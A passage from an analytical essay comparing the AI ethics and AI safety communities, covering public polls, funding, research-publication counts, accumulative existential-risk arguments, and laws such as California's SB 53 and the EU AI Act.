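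In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, people who described their concerns in their own words often mentioned job losses, and misinformation was the second major theme. According to TechSpot, the Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier. If people had a fixed supply of worry, we would expect alarm about rogue AI to have reduced this concern. But AI also improved a great deal in those two years, which could have increased every kind of worry and hidden a small crowding-out effect.

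When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, but only 41 per cent about a technology ending the human race. The 41 per cent is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, because Quinnipiac asked specifically about future AI. Job losses and misinformation are not the main subjects of *Coded Bias*, so these polls do not show whether the public has lost interest in biased software.

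Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harm, as Harris often does.

### News coverage and money

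News coverage should be easy to study, but nobody seems to have published a good count of stories about each kind of harm before and after 2023. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often raises existential themes. That study covers one product in one country soon after its launch, so it can't show what those stories replaced.

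Any count would also have to separate the share of coverage from the amount. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about AI in 2022, 30 of them about bias, and 400 in 2024, 60 of them about bias. A critic could fairly say that bias had lost prominence, because its share fell from 30 to 15 per cent, but the number of stories about it would have doubled.

The funding figures are also hard to compare, because they cover different periods and leave out what companies and governments spend. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, such as protecting rights and workers. In October 2025, a group that included both foundations announced Humanity AI, a further programme worth $500 million over five years. On the safety side, Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, offered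 about $40 million for technical research in a single round in early 2025. Some of the money pledged may have been going to such work anyway. Still, both large pledges for present problems came after the extinction statement of May 2023, which counts somewhat against the view that alarm about extinction drew money away from those problems.

Governments provide clearer examples of present harm getting less attention. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had a limited staff and chose between kinds of harm, much as Buolamwini feared.

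Such choices can have reasons other than fear of extinction. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's guidance on AI risk. It did so out of political hostility to work on those subjects, and it was also sceptical of AI safety regulation.

### Two fields that rarely meet

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers, overtaking AI ethics in 2025. Ethics research still grew both in number, from 318 papers to 1,213, and in share, from about 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. The counts don't show whether it would have grown faster without competition from safety research.

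Silva's findings about what the papers study are more troubling. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mention Black communities. This is partly because Silva told the models to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem. Silva therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their category, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race that appeared only in the body of a paper.

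Safety research at these conferences also focuses less on catastrophe than its critics might expect. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most are about how models work internally, how attackers can make them misbehave, or how to train them to behave well. Much of this work is useful for products people already use. However, Silva's count excludes company reports and unpublished papers, which contain a good deal of the research on catastrophic risk.

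AI companies' policies on when to restrict a model are narrower still. According to Silva, most have thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. A company may test for bias under another policy, but finding it would not trigger the safeguards that a dangerous capability would.

Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorship because they considered citations a noisier sign of contact, so their results do not show how much the two communities read each other. In their network, five steps from co-author to co-author connect 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent if the same people were labelled at random. The communities are therefore less connected than random labelling would produce, but not cut off from each other.

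Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections between the safety and ethics communities depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the community labels. Most of this dependence therefore reflects how these researchers collaborate in general rather than the quarrel between safety and ethics.

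A gap between two fields does not mean that one is crowding out the other, but it may still waste effort. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks with reviewers from both fields, and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to get round its safeguards while treating groups fairly. Their most useful suggestion for the subject of *Coded Bias* is that auditors should borrow safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model. Buolamwini and Gebru could count the mistakes on darker-skinned women's faces but could not find the cause. Such tools might help auditors find it, if companies gave them enough access.

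Silva warns against joining the fields by absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". A joint benchmark with fifty questions about bioweapons and one about bias would be an example.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

If present harms could lead to catastrophe, the two sides would have less to compete over. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made an early version of this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

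*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea further. Kasirzadeh calls the usual story, in which a superintelligent machine causes a sudden disaster, "decisive". In the "accumulative" alternative, many smaller AI harms weaken the economy, politics and public trust, and make one another worse. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

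Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

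One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic illustrates how fast trouble can spread, but it is a poor example of irreversible collapse because most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario also relies heavily on the cyber attack and the wars. It shows how accumulated harms could end in catastrophe but not how likely that is, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to examine it further.

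The argument suits *The Social Dilemma* better than *Coded Bias*. Harris had already argued that feeds leave society less able to deal with climate change, which amounts to an accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh also counts discrimination among the contributing harms, but accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and a landlord's faulty entry system is unlikely to contribute much to the collapse of a civilisation. A funder who cared only about extinction could therefore use the theory to support research on propaganda and still ignore wrongful arrests. Buolamwini's case does not depend on the theory, because jailing an innocent person is wrong even if it does not threaten civilisation.

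Kasirzadeh's practical proposal is easier to accept. Regulators in each sector would watch for harms that build up and share what they find, while a central body would oversee the most advanced models, with neither replacing the other.

### Laws that cover one harm or both

Silva cites new laws on frontier AI in California and New York as signs that politics has moved away from harms to the public. California's law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, co-sponsored the bill.

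Two weeks later Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made employers tell workers about automated decisions and stopped them from relying on software alone to sack people. He said the bill's rules were too broad, and he gave no sign that the frontier law had reduced his interest in AI. The same day, he signed a law on companion chatbots, which Megan Garcia had supported after her son's death. Signing the frontier law and then vetoing the workplace bill looks like the trade that critics describe, but employers' lobbying explains the veto at least as well as fear of extinction does.

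The European Union addresses both kinds of harm in one law. Its AI Act sets rules for software used in hiring, credit and policing, and separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. Both communities had some influence on the rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover these models, and in April 2023, weeks after the quarrel over the pause letter, Gebru and other AI ethics researchers published a brief in which they asked for the same thing.

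The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but that November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for hiring, credit and policing by up to 16 months. Digital rights groups protested. The Commission said that technical standards were not ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The proposal would delay the protections closest to those that *Coded Bias* calls for, but the Commission did not cite worry about catastrophe as a reason.

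According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee sided with the critics after hearing the argument. It concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but it also thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The federal government has threatened American state laws against biased software as well as those on frontier models. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state rules on AI, which would have blocked both. Encode and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing Colorado's law on algorithmic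 discrimination as an example of what was wrong with them.

### Shared demands and real conflicts

Both communities want people outside the companies to test AI systems. Raji has worked for years to get auditors access and legal protection, and safety researchers want outsiders to examine frontier models before release. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans also supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

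Testing for present harm and testing for future catastrophe require different resources. An auditor checking whether facial recognition software misidentifies Black women needs thousands of photographs and the version the police use. An evaluator checking whether a model could help build a weapon may need an unreleased model and a security clearance. An agency could do both jobs, but it would have to hire different people and divide its budget between them, which makes the critics' worry about scarce attention concrete.

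Incident reporting raises a similar problem. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a wrongful arrest after a false face match would not count. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it can cover discrimination as well as deaths. Campaigners from both sides could support the European wording without compromising their own aims.

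Liability has broad support as well. Gebru wants builders to answer for what their products do, and the Center for Humane Technology includes a duty of care in its programme. But many of the harms in *Coded Bias* came from decisions by buyers, such as a school district, a landlord and a police force, and a law that applies only to frontier developers would not cover them. People who fear extinction have a different objection, which is that nobody would be left to sue. They therefore want limits that apply beforehand, including a ban on superintelligence.

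Many AI ethics researchers think that supporting a ban on superintelligence means accepting the industry's own advertising, whereas the ban's supporters think that audits and lawsuits would come too late. The two sides also disagree somewhat about openness. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to disclose their training data, and many AI ethics researchers favour open models that outsiders can study. Safety researchers often worry that publishing a powerful model would let anyone remove its safeguards. A law could meet Gebru's demand without settling the argument about open models, because a company could disclose its data and still keep the model private.
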